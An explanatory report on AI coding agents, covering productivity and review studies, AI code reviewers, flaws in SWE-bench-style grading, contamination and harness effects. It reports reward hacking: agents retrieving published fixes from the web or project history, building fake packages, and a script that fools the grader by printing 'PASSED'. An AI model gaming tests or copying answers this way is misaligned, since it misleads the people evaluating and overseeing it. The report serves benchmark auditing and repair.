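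The early adopters were already much more productive than their colleagues, so simply comparing users with non-users would have exaggerated the benefit. He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI, and adjusted for the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. If a developer's output rose by 30% while those colleagues' output rose by 10%, the estimated effect would be about 18% (1.30 ÷ 1.10). This method assumes that adopters would otherwise have followed the same trend as their colleagues. Adopters' output was flat before they started using AI, which supports the assumption, but the tools were not randomly assigned.

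The announcement hardly changed output. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing with use, reaching about 1.5 times the earlier level by April 2026. The later growth is harder to attribute to AI, because developers who produce more also use the tools more.

The company's raw average grew faster, from 21.2 pull requests per active developer per month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, the tenth month after the announcement. Much of the extra increase came in early 2026 and affected everyone at once, so the researchers can't tell how much of it AI caused.

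Developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the median one grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But more code isn't necessarily more useful, and the researchers couldn't measure the value of the added changes.

### Reviewers could not keep up

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, which doubled the load per reviewer. The company coped mainly by giving more of the reviewing to AI.

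| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

Despite these percentages, people didn't review less. Because the total number of pull requests tripled, they commented on roughly 1.7 times as many as before, or about 1.1 times as many per reviewer. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. The amount of careful review per person therefore stayed about the same, but it was spread over far more code.

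An approval without comment isn't always careless, because a good change may need none. But careful review stayed slow. Among merged pull requests with written human comments, the slowest tenth took at least about 73 hours from first commit to merge in 2026, compared with about 63 before the increase. The company sped up overall by sending fewer changes through review with written comments.

Discussion of each change can increase even as a project merges many more changes. Li, Ye and Olowoniyi (2026), in *Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era*, tracked vLLM and SGLang, two open-source projects that make software for running language models. In both, comments per merged pull request rose about fourfold while monthly merges grew roughly twentyfold. Some of those comments came from bots, and the researchers couldn't measure how much of the code AI had written.

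### Whether less review did harm

He et al. found no increase in reverted changes or in bug fixes soon after merging, though one would expect both to rise if reviewers were letting more bad code through. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

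Much of the lost human review may have been unnecessary, perhaps because the changes were already good or because the AI reviewers caught what people would have caught. People also still looked at 68% of the changes and may have picked the riskiest ones.

The other reading is that these measures miss the harm. A revert happens only if somebody notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and decides that undoing it is the best remedy. Reverting the shop's bad migration, for example, wouldn't restore the prices. Merely confusing or repetitive code may cause no trouble for a year. The two-week comparison also leaves out any bug that a different developer fixes.

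Bug-fix pull requests per developer also grew 2.6 times with AI use, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests overall. He and colleagues can't tell whether those fixes repaired old defects or new ones that AI had introduced. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, and the data doesn't support a stronger conclusion.

A much larger study also found no sign that agents introduce more bugs than people. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) covers over 60 million bug fixes and checks who had last changed the same file before each one. For all three agents compared, AI had made that earlier change less often than its share of the project's commits would suggest. However, agents may work more in files that rarely need fixing, and this method too counts only the bugs that somebody found. Lighter review could therefore still be causing damage that builds up slowly, but nobody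 has shown this at this company.

### Human review and acceptance by product

Products differ widely in how often a person reviews their merged changes, at least in public data. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) covers 230 merged pull requests by agents between 7 May and 5 June 2026, from public repositories that belonged to an organization or had at least 10 stars. Somebody other than the author had reviewed 55.7% of them. Amplifying also gives each agent's overall merge rate. The last column of the table comes from *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026), which covers 7,156 pull requests, mostly from 2025.

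| Agent | Merged changes with human review (Amplifying) | Merge rate (Amplifying) | Merge rate (Pinna and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 87.5% | 66.4% | 74.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 78.3% | 80.5% | 68.0% |
| Devin | 41.7% | 61.3% | 61.6% |
| OpenAI Codex | 38.7% | 87.1% | 77.9% |
| Jules | 37.5% | 43.3% | not included |
| Claude Code | 33.3% | 91.5% | 71.9% |

Readers can't use the first column to rank these products by how well people supervise them. Amplifying doesn't say how many of the 230 changes came from each agent. If the split were even, each agent would have about 38, and Claude Code's true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 49%. The figures for Devin, Codex and Jules all fall within that range. Cursor's lead over Claude Code would be too large to attribute to chance, but it could still come from how Amplifying collected the sample.

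Who counts as a reviewer probably matters a lot. Copilot's cloud agent opens a pull request under its own name, so the person who requested the work can count as an independent reviewer. A developer who runs Claude Code locally normally opens the pull request under their own name, so their own review doesn't count as independent, however careful it was.

The sample is also self-selected. An agent that works through a developer's account may leave no public trace, especially if the developer has turned attribution off, and the sample excludes private repositories. Someone working alone on a public project may have no colleague to review the change. Amplifying describes its figures as a floor and a proxy, "not a census".

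Merge rates depend just as much on the sample. Claude Code has the highest rate in Amplifying's data but only the third highest in the data from Pinna and colleagues, which includes only 139 of its pull requests. Copilot's rate is 80.5% in one dataset and 68.0% in the other, and *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports 45%. Pinna and colleagues counted only closed pull requests that somebody other than the creator had reviewed or commented on, so their data excludes any that a developer merged alone.

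Acceptance rates also vary by the kind of task. In the same data, maintainers accepted 84% of routine chores and 82% of documentation changes, but only 66% of new features and 55% of performance improvements. An agent that mostly writes documentation will therefore look better than one that mostly builds features. No agent was best at everything, and Pinna and colleagues conclude that the task generally matters more than the agent. Bug fixes are an important exception, since maintainers accepted 83.0% of those from Codex but 45.6% of those from Devin.

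Acceptance also depends on who submits a change. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares changes within five repositories, where maintainers merged 41% of agents' pull requests, almost all from Devin, and 80% of people's. Maintainers approved agents' changes less often, but they merged approved changes at the same rate whoever had written them. In one project, they merged a deletion submitted under a person's name, while the same deletion stalled under a bot's account. Where the person running the agent could also merge its work, that person accepted the agent's fixes about as often as a maintainer's own.

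*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) similarly finds that maintainers merged fewer changes when agents openly made them, but not when the agent's role was undisclosed. Reviewers may be stricter when they see an agent's name, or developers may check work more carefully before submitting it as their own. A high merge rate can therefore reflect good code, easy tasks, or developers approving their own agents' work.

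### How people review agents' changes

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests in popular open-source repositories and found no recorded review on 61% of them. Another 23% had reviews only from AI agents, and about 16% showed some human participation.

In repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' changes and 30.8% of the human-written ones. Much open-source code evidently gets no recorded human review, whoever writes it. Some maintainers may also read a change and merge it without commenting, and Duma and colleagues had to count those cases as unreviewed.

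About 26% of human comments on agents' changes told an AI agent to do something, such as fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on human changes, so the number of comments can overstate how closely people evaluated the code. Zhong and colleagues found that conversations were 11.8% longer when people reviewed agents' code. In one conversation, the agent offered to open a second pull request but later replied that it couldn't.

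*Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida, 2026) examined 25,264 agent pull requests from mid-2025 and found that a single developer usually did all the reviewing and made any corrections. One reviewer may be enough for the typical project in the data, which had only one or two agent pull requests in three months.

Review works less well for people who submit changes in bulk. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source projects for AI research and development. People reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. For the most prolific submitters, the review rate dropped below 30%, whether or not they visibly used AI. Submission volume may therefore explain more of the missing review than AI authorship does.

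In a survey of 239 practitioners for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), most said they initially trust AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones. Reviewers wanted clear human accountability for AI-written pull requests, but described checking them in largely the same ways as human work.

### What AI reviewers catch

An AI reviewer is a model that reads a proposed change and comments on it, usually within minutes. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested such reviewers on 1,000 past pull requests from 98 open-source repositories. Each pull request contained a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. The reviewers were not told about the bug, and it counted as caught if it appeared among a reviewer's top five comments.

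The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9% of the bugs at an average cost of about $3 per review. It found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge and 64.2% of those they had missed. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, caught 47.7% of the bugs. Progress is so fast that the best score may already be out of date.

The human score on this test is 50% because half of the bugs in the sample are ones that reviewers caught and half are ones they missed, so it doesn't show that people generally catch half of all bugs. Adding the AI's catches to the human ones gives 50% + (50% × 64.2%), or about 82%. That total assumes people would review just as carefully if an AI also reviewed the code. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found a larger number of minor problems but not of serious ones.

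Agents did worse on large changes and on bugs that were not visible in the changed lines. On two private repositories at a large company, where understanding a change more often required knowledge of the project, performance dropped by up to 25.5%. Agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%, and they rarely ran the code.

The models also treated descriptions of the code as accurate. In one case, a code comment and the pull request's description both stated the intended behavior, and every model accepted the faulty line as correct. This is a particular concern with coding agents because they readily write confident descriptions of their own work.

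This test measures how many known bugs a reviewer finds, but not how many of its other comments waste the author's time. Zhong and colleagues found that developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people. Some rejected suggestions were probably sound but not worth the effort. People also raised a wider range of issues, while over 95% of the AI comments were about improving code or finding defects. On the bug test, people were better at catching problems that would make code hard to maintain.

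### When the author and reviewer make the same mistakes

A second check helps most when it fails on different cases from the first. Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of bugs. Together they miss only 9% if their misses are independent (0.3 × 0.3), but still 30% if they always miss the same bugs. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer from the same model family as the model that wrote the code is closer to the second case, because the two share much of their training. A model that misinterprets a request when writing the code may misinterpret it the same way when reviewing the code.

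Agents that review agent-written code are often reviewing their own work. In the data from Zhong and colleagues, agents began 928 review conversations on agent-written code, and in 872 of them the agent was reviewing code it had written itself.

Two experiments give the argument limited support. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) used 30 pieces of code and writing by Claude Opus 4.6, with five errors planted in each. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so its advantage may have come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer rather than from using two different models. Song also tested only planted errors, whereas a model should be most likely to overlook its own mistakes.

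Xiang, Zhang and colleagues did use the models' own mistakes in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026). Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each tried 116 programming-contest problems. A reviewer then read each solution and returned a final version without being able to run the code.

| Author | Reviewer | Solved before review | Solved after review | Failures fixed | Correct solutions broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
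| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of its own 33 failures, so a model can correct some of its own mistakes, although some of these fixes may have come from luck on a second attempt. Claude fixed 26 of the same 33. On Claude's ten failures, the two reviewers did equally well, but GPT-5.5 also broke 13 correct solutions. Switching to another company's model helped only when the new reviewer was the stronger programmer. A reviewer that can only comment on a pull request is less dangerous, since somebody can reject a bad suggestion.

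Reviewers can't check a change against a requirement that nobody wrote down. *The Specification as Quality Gate* argues that an AI reviewer without a separate specification can only compare the code with itself. If the shop's bug report included a requirement to preserve existing prices, any reviewer, human or AI, would have a reason to question the deleted column.

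## How a coding benchmark is graded and where grading fails

Coding benchmarks grade changes with hidden tests instead of a human reviewer. When a requirement isn't written down, the tests can pass a bad change because they don't check for it, or reject a good one because they check for something the agent had no way of knowing. A score can therefore be too high or too low. Audits have found many errors of both kinds in the best-known coding benchmarks.

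### From a bug report to a score

Most of these benchmarks are modeled on SWE-bench, which came out in 2023. Its 2,294 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects, and each task is a problem that the project's own programmers have already solved. One comes from Django, a framework for building websites. Django let people register usernames that ended in an invisible line break. Somebody reported this, and the project merged a small fix to the pattern that usernames must match.

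A task like this turns into a score in five steps:

1. The benchmark's makers save a copy of the project as it was just before the fix, along with the text of the bug report.
2. They split the merged pull request in two. The change to the program becomes the reference patch, and the new or changed tests become the hidden tests.
3. They choose two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after, so they can detect damage to features that already worked.
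4. The agent gets the old code and the bug report, without the tests or the reference patch, and edits the code until it stops.
5. The benchmark's software runs both groups of tests on the agent's version. The agent passes the task only if every test passes.

For the Django bug, a fail-to-pass test could submit a username that ends in a line break and check that Django rejects it. The agent's code can differ from the original programmer's, as long as it passes the tests.

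The resolve rate normally counts one attempt at each task. There is no partial credit, so a patch that fails one test out of forty counts the same as an empty one. Brand and Denain (2025) note in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that this benchmark runs only the test files that the original pull request touched, so an agent can break something elsewhere in the project and still pass.

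### How Verified and Pro changed the recipe

Many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair because some bug reports were too vague to act on and some tests rejected good fixes. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three people checking each one, and in August 2024 released the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. According to *UTBoost* (2025), a study of how rigorously SWE-bench grades agents, 93 developers took part in the review.

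This filtering made the benchmark fairer but narrower, because small, clearly described bugs were the most likely to pass. The reviewers estimated that 91% of the remaining tasks would each take an engineer who knew the project less than an hour. Nearly half of the tasks come from a single project, Django.

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) rewrites vague tasks instead of discarding them. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. For each task, people wrote a new problem statement and a list of requirements and, where necessary, named the functions that the tests would call. The benchmark excludes fixes of ten lines or fewer, and the average reference patch changes 107 lines across four files.

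Pro's makers also tried to keep the tasks out of models' training data. They took open-source tasks only from projects with "copyleft" licenses, which require people who distribute modified versions to share them on the same terms. They hoped this would deter AI companies from training on the code. They also bought private code from startups. Pro has a public set of 731 tasks, a secret set of 858 and a commercial set of 276. Most of the arguments about Pro concern the public set.

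### How grading errors change a score

Suppose an agent truly solves a share *t* of the tasks. The tests reject a valid solution with probability *a* and pass an invalid one with probability *b*. The agent's expected score *S* is then:

S = t(1 − a) + (1 − t)b

The first term is the valid solutions that pass, and the second is the invalid ones that pass. Here are two imaginary agents:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
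|---|---|---|
| Truly solved (*t*) | 70% | 50% |
| Valid solutions rejected (*a*) | 10% | 10% |
| Invalid solutions passed (*b*) | 20% | 40% |
| Score from valid solutions | 63% | 45% |
| Score from invalid solutions | 6% | 20% |
| Benchmark score (*S*) | 69% | 65% |

Agent A is 20 points better but scores only 4 points higher. If both agents had a *b* of 20%, B would score 55% and the gap would be 14 points. The gap therefore shrinks mostly because B's bad patches pass more often than A's. This could happen if B tends to leave out special cases that the tests don't cover, while A's mistakes usually make a test fail.

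If the grading error rates are the same for two agents, the agents will normally stay in the right order, because the real gap between them is only multiplied by 1 − a − b, where a and b are the two error rates. Different error rates can reverse the order. If half of agent B's invalid patches passed, it would score 70% and rank above the better agent.

The company Datacurve tried to measure both error rates for Pro and for its own benchmark, DeepSWE. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve drew 30 tasks from each benchmark, ran 10 model configurations three times on every task, and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. Pro's tests rejected 24% of the correct patches and passed 8.5% of the wrong ones. The figures for DeepSWE were 1.1% and 0.3%.

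Datacurve was promoting a competing benchmark, and its sample of 30 tasks was small. If its figures for Pro applied to every agent, an agent that solved every task would score only 76%, but leading models have scored above 80%. Either the sample was unrepresentative or the tests rejected fewer of those models' valid patches, as one would expect if the models had been exposed to information about the tests.

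The formula also counts a copied official fix as a real solution, because the patch is valid even though the agent didn't work out how to fix the bug.

### OpenAI's audit of Verified

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to early 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, to find out whether the models or the tasks were holding scores back. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. The review found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

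The most common fault, in 35.5% of the tasks, was a test that required the fix to be written in one particular way. For example, one task from the code-checking tool Pylint requires diagrams that show the types declared in a program. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description doesn't mention, so an agent that solves the problem but gives its function another name fails before the tests begin.

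In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For example, one pull request to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three problems with the same function. The task description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.

The 59.4% comes from tasks that OpenAI picked because a strong model kept failing them. Such tasks are more likely to be broken, so the rate doesn't apply to Verified as a whole. The 82 broken tasks are 16.4% of Verified's 500, still well above the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain had estimated in June 2025. If no model could pass those 82 honestly, the highest possible honest score would be about 84%, only three points above the best score at the time. Verified was close to saturation, the point where leading models score too near the maximum for their scores to show which is better.

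However, some models passed tasks that should have been almost impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. One task's tests require a new Django setting named `edit_only`, which the description doesn't clearly ask for. The model wrote in its reasoning that a setting with this name had been added to Django "around 4.1 or 4.2", and decided to add it.

### Testing for contamination

This is an example of contamination, the presence of benchmark tasks or their solutions in a model's training data. Contamination is hard to avoid when the tasks come from popular public projects, because the bug reports, fixes and release notes are online.

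One way to test for contamination is to ask a model for details it hasn't been shown. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in Verified, with up to 15 turns to try different approaches. Given only the ID of the Django username task, Gemini returned the exact new pattern and the line numbers where it belonged. Each of the three models could reproduce the fix or exact wording from the description for some tasks.

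GPT-5 had access to the answers and might have revealed parts of them, so OpenAI used another model to check for leaks. A bigger weakness is that OpenAI published striking examples without reporting how many of the 500 tasks each model had memorized.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), human experts revealed each bug report to a model a little at a time and noted when it produced specific details they hadn't yet shown it. Every model tested did this on more than 65% of the tasks, and on more than 18% it recalled part of the actual fix or its tests. The 65% probably includes some good guesses, since a programmer who knows Django well could also name the file that checks usernames.

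A model might remember a task without that memory raising its score, so Chen and colleagues disguised the projects and tested the models again. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions (Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), reordered the code, and rewrote the part near the bug without changing what it did. The four models' scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points.

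Unfamiliar names might make any project harder to work on, so the researchers also disguised tasks that were newer than the models. The agents needed more steps on these, but their scores stayed about the same, which suggests that lost familiarity caused most of the earlier drop. That drop was also much smaller than 65 points, so the models evidently didn't need memory to solve many of the tasks they recognized. The four models were small or older, and the effect on the strongest models could differ.

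In tests by Deng and colleagues, GPT-5 solved 41.8% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks but only 15.7% of its commercial tasks, which use private code from startups. Contamination might explain some of this gap, but the startups' code may also have been harder to work with.

Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI and Anthropic both put footnotes about memorization beside scores in their own product announcements.

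### OpenAI's audit of Pro

When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores on 23 February 2026, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, because its test for contamination had found fewer and milder cases in Pro. The next day, the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* urged people not to switch. It described an audit of 100 random Pro tasks, done with Claude's help, which found that many tests barely checked the requested feature.

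In one task, invited users of the forum software NodeBB were supposed to be able to register without an email address. Both tests supplied an email address, so neither checked this. In a task from Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, an agent that wrote the "is not one of" operator correctly would fail. The original programmers had made the operator behave exactly like "is one of", and their tests contained the same mistake. They later corrected it, but the benchmark had copied the earlier version.

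In July 2026, OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about Pro. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* notes that scores on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of that rise may come from changes in how companies ran the test, since Deng and colleagues had already reported 43.6% for their best model.

An automated filter flagged 286 of the tasks, and OpenAI had these reviewed in two ways. Codex agents investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision that 200 were broken (27.4% of the public set). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the real number could be higher.

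Many of the faults were the same as in Verified, even though Pro's makers had added requirements to prevent them. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the book catalog OpenLibrary, where the instructions ask for one space and the hidden test expects two. OpenAI says these faults arise because the tests come from pull requests. Programmers write them to check one particular change, usually after discussing it with colleagues, and don't try to allow for every other solution.

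### How agents pass broken tasks

If 30% of the tasks are broken, an agent that passes every sound task scores 70%. A score of 80.3% means that it must also have passed broken tasks worth at least 10.3 points, or about a third of them. The minimum depends on whose count is right:

| Who judged the tasks | Broken tasks | Highest score from sound tasks | Smallest share of broken tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
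| Agents and a researcher | 27.4% | 72.6% | 28% |
| OpenAI's overall estimate | 30% | 70% | 34% |
| Engineers | 34.1% | 65.9% | 42% |

Part of the explanation is that some broken tasks are too easy. The engineers judged weak tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, which an agent can pass with an incomplete fix. But even an agent that passed all of these would need another 5 points from tasks with other faults.

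Many of those other faults make a task unfair without making it impossible. An agent may pick the function name that the tests expect because the project uses similar names elsewhere. It may also remember the official fix from training, or find it online while it works.

Agents did look up fixes, some of them very often. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that Cursor, a coding company, used a model to review the records of 731 attempts at Pro by Claude Opus 4.8. In 63% of the successful attempts, the agent had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. It usually found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the public web. In other cases, it searched the project's saved history, which still contained the later commit that fixed the bug.

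When Cursor removed the history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one percentage point. Cursor promotes its private benchmark as an alternative, but it had little to gain from reporting that its own model had the largest drop in the study.

An agent that looks up a fix might also have been able to write one. Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 of Opus 4.8's 87.1 points, yet its score fell by only 14 points. If nothing else changed, the model could still pass about three-quarters of those tasks without looking anything up, although it may have remembered some of the answers.

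A score that depends on finding published fixes is weak evidence of how well an agent would handle a bug with no published fix, such as one in the price column of a shop's own database. A developer might still be pleased if an agent found a public fix for their bug.

Benchmark operators can close off these sources. The research organization Epoch AI deletes all project history after the original bug report and blocks network access, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. The analytics company Artificial Analysis removed Pro from its coding index in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's audit, because models had copied solutions from the project history.

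### Repairing the old tasks

SWE-Bench Pro's makers have since repaired it. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 731 public tasks, corrected 391 and dropped 89. For 223 of the corrected tasks, the only task-specific change was to the files that run the tests or read their results, so not all of the 480 corrected or dropped tasks had unfair tests.

Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking suspected faults. If a hidden test required something the instructions didn't mention, they added it to the instructions and left the test unchanged. An engineer who had never seen the original task or its solution then had to solve the task using the revised instructions. They discarded most tasks with weak tests because they had decided not to write new tests.

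In one task, an agent has to list the applications on a Mac. When the agent couldn't read an application's name, the test accepted only "Sample", but agents that followed the instructions returned "Sample.app". After the engineers added an instruction to remove the ending, all five systems solved the task, which no system had solved before. Many failures on the old version therefore came from the instructions rather than the agents.

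Dan and colleagues also found ways to cheat the old grading software, which ran the tests in the same environment the agent had worked in. A script they wrote got full marks without fixing anything, because it replaced Python with a program that printed "PASSED". Some real agents built fake versions of software packages that they couldn't download. The new version copies only the agent's code changes into a clean environment and runs the tests there. While the agent works, it can connect only to its own model.

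The repaired benchmark is nearly saturated. The best system solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks and the next best 99.1%, a difference of about two tasks. Dan and colleagues therefore also report results for the 51 hardest tasks, where scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%.

A score of 99.4% doesn't mean that an agent can do 99.4% of a programmer's work, or even of the work in these projects. The tasks are public and older than the models, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that their changes don't address memorization. They also chose some of the tasks to examine because Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 had failed them. Checking failures more closely than successes tends to raise those models' scores, even if every correction is fair. The engineers did limit this effect by rejecting the suspected fault in 45 tasks.

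*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of similar tasks used to train agents. In 1,091 of the 2,265 tasks, or 48%, the tests rejected a different fix that the auditing models considered reasonable. The researchers confirmed each rejection by running the fix. Repairs are also slow, and only 184 of 588 automatic attempts passed the researchers' checks.

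### Writing new tasks and better tests

Benchmark makers can avoid inheriting these faults by writing new tasks. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE has 113 original tasks set in 91 open-source projects. The solutions have never been submitted to those projects, so an agent can't find them in the project history. People wrote the tests by hand to check what the program does, regardless of how the code is written. This takes a lot of work, which is probably why there are only 113 tasks. Published tasks can still end up in the training data of later models.

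Keeping the tasks private prevents that. Cursor builds CursorBench from its own code and the sessions in which people wrote it. But nobody outside the company can check whether the tasks are fair. Ganhotra argues that every published score, including one from a private benchmark, should come with a record of how people reviewed the tasks, what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests contain, and how they checked for leaks.

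Other benchmarks try to catch code written only to satisfy the tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent visible tests that check each feature separately, then grades it with hidden tests that use the features together, as a real user would. An agent that wrote code only to pass the visible tests should do much worse on the hidden ones. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) calls for benchmarks to report how often agents took shortcuts, alongside their scores.

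Benchmark makers can also test the tests. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) turns real sessions between developers and agents into tasks and checks the tests for both kinds of grading error. A solver attempts each task from its description alone, and if the tests reject a good solution, they are too strict. The researchers also run the tests on mutants, versions of the program with deliberate mistakes. If a mutant passes, the tests are too weak. For the shop's price bug, a useful mutant would be the migration that deletes the old column. The tests would catch it only if they put prices in the database before the migration and checked that the prices were still there afterwards.

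## What a comparison between coding agents measures

Even with perfect tests, a benchmark score would describe only one setup. "Claude Code scored 58" means that one model, in one version of the harness, scored 58 with limited time and money in an environment the tester chose. Someone who installs the same product and changes any of these may get quite different results.

A coding agent's score can depend heavily on how much reasoning effort the user sets for the model. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Code vs. Codex* compares the two products on an index that averages three benchmarks. GPT-6.2 Astra in Codex scores 36 at the lowest effort setting, at $0.70 per task, and 53 at the highest, at $5.12. A higher setting can also cost more without raising the score. Claude Fable 5.2 in Claude Code scores 58 on "high" at $7.51 per task, but 56 on "max" at $44.22.

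Testers also make choices that affect the score. The chart in Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* shows each model at whichever effort setting scored best, and picking the best of several noisy results tends to inflate a model's score. According to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, attempts that run out of time score zero. If a model refuses a task on safety grounds, some products hand the task to another model and the result counts as usual, so a score listed under one model can include another model's work.

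### Same model, different harness

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured what the harness contributes by running seven models in Claude Code, in the open-source product OpenCode, and in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is the command line. They also repeated runs with nothing changed to distinguish harness effects from luck, since an agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time. They kept the agents offline because, in early runs with web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the official fix in 71% of attempts.

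On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, switching harnesses typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. Switching models changed 26%. On 445 other tasks, the average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent across four models was 0.2 percentage points, with a margin of error that excludes a 2-point difference. A strong model also seems able to do without much of what Claude Code provides. Removing the file-editing tools, removing the command line, or going back to a year-old version each changed Claude Opus 5's score on the hard tasks by at most one task.

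Some combinations did show a real effect. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses. When a reply hit the maximum length, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not, and 33 of the 34 OpenCode attempts that ended this way failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, however, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points, so testing only one of these models would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

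The harness affected cost more than success. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much as OpenCode but didn't solve detectably more tasks. With Claude Opus 5.5, the costs of all three harnesses were within 10% of each other. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens (the word fragments models process) of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But a harness that sends fewer tokens per step can still be expensive if the model needs more steps to finish.

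Two other tests had similar results. GitHub ran Copilot and rival harnesses on the same models at least five times each, and nearly all the differences were within the normal variation between runs, though GitHub would presumably have preferred to report a clear win for Copilot. Dan and colleagues found that, for models anyone can download, the harness affected cost more than accuracy.

Much larger gaps appear in *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026), a June paper by staff at Tessl, which sells tools for coding agents. *Position* lists scores for Claude Opus 4.6 in nine harnesses on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The scores range from 58.0% in Claude Code to 79.8% in ForgeCode, with stated errors under 3 points. Chance can't explain a gap that big, but the figures come from a public leaderboard, not a controlled experiment, and some entrants may have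 tuned their harness for this benchmark or used different settings. The connection between a harness and a benchmark can also change the score substantially. Liu and Han cite a study by Zheng and colleagues in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one.

A harness probably matters most when the model's context window is small. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) kept the model fixed and changed how the harness shortened old tool results and responded to stalled work. With a context window of 20,480 tokens, which is very small for a coding agent, these changes raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169.

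Even when scores are close, the harness can change which failures a supervisor has to watch for. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three harnesses and found that each harness had its own typical way of failing, whichever model it used. OpenCode, for example, tended to idle until time ran out.

### Harness changes beside model upgrades

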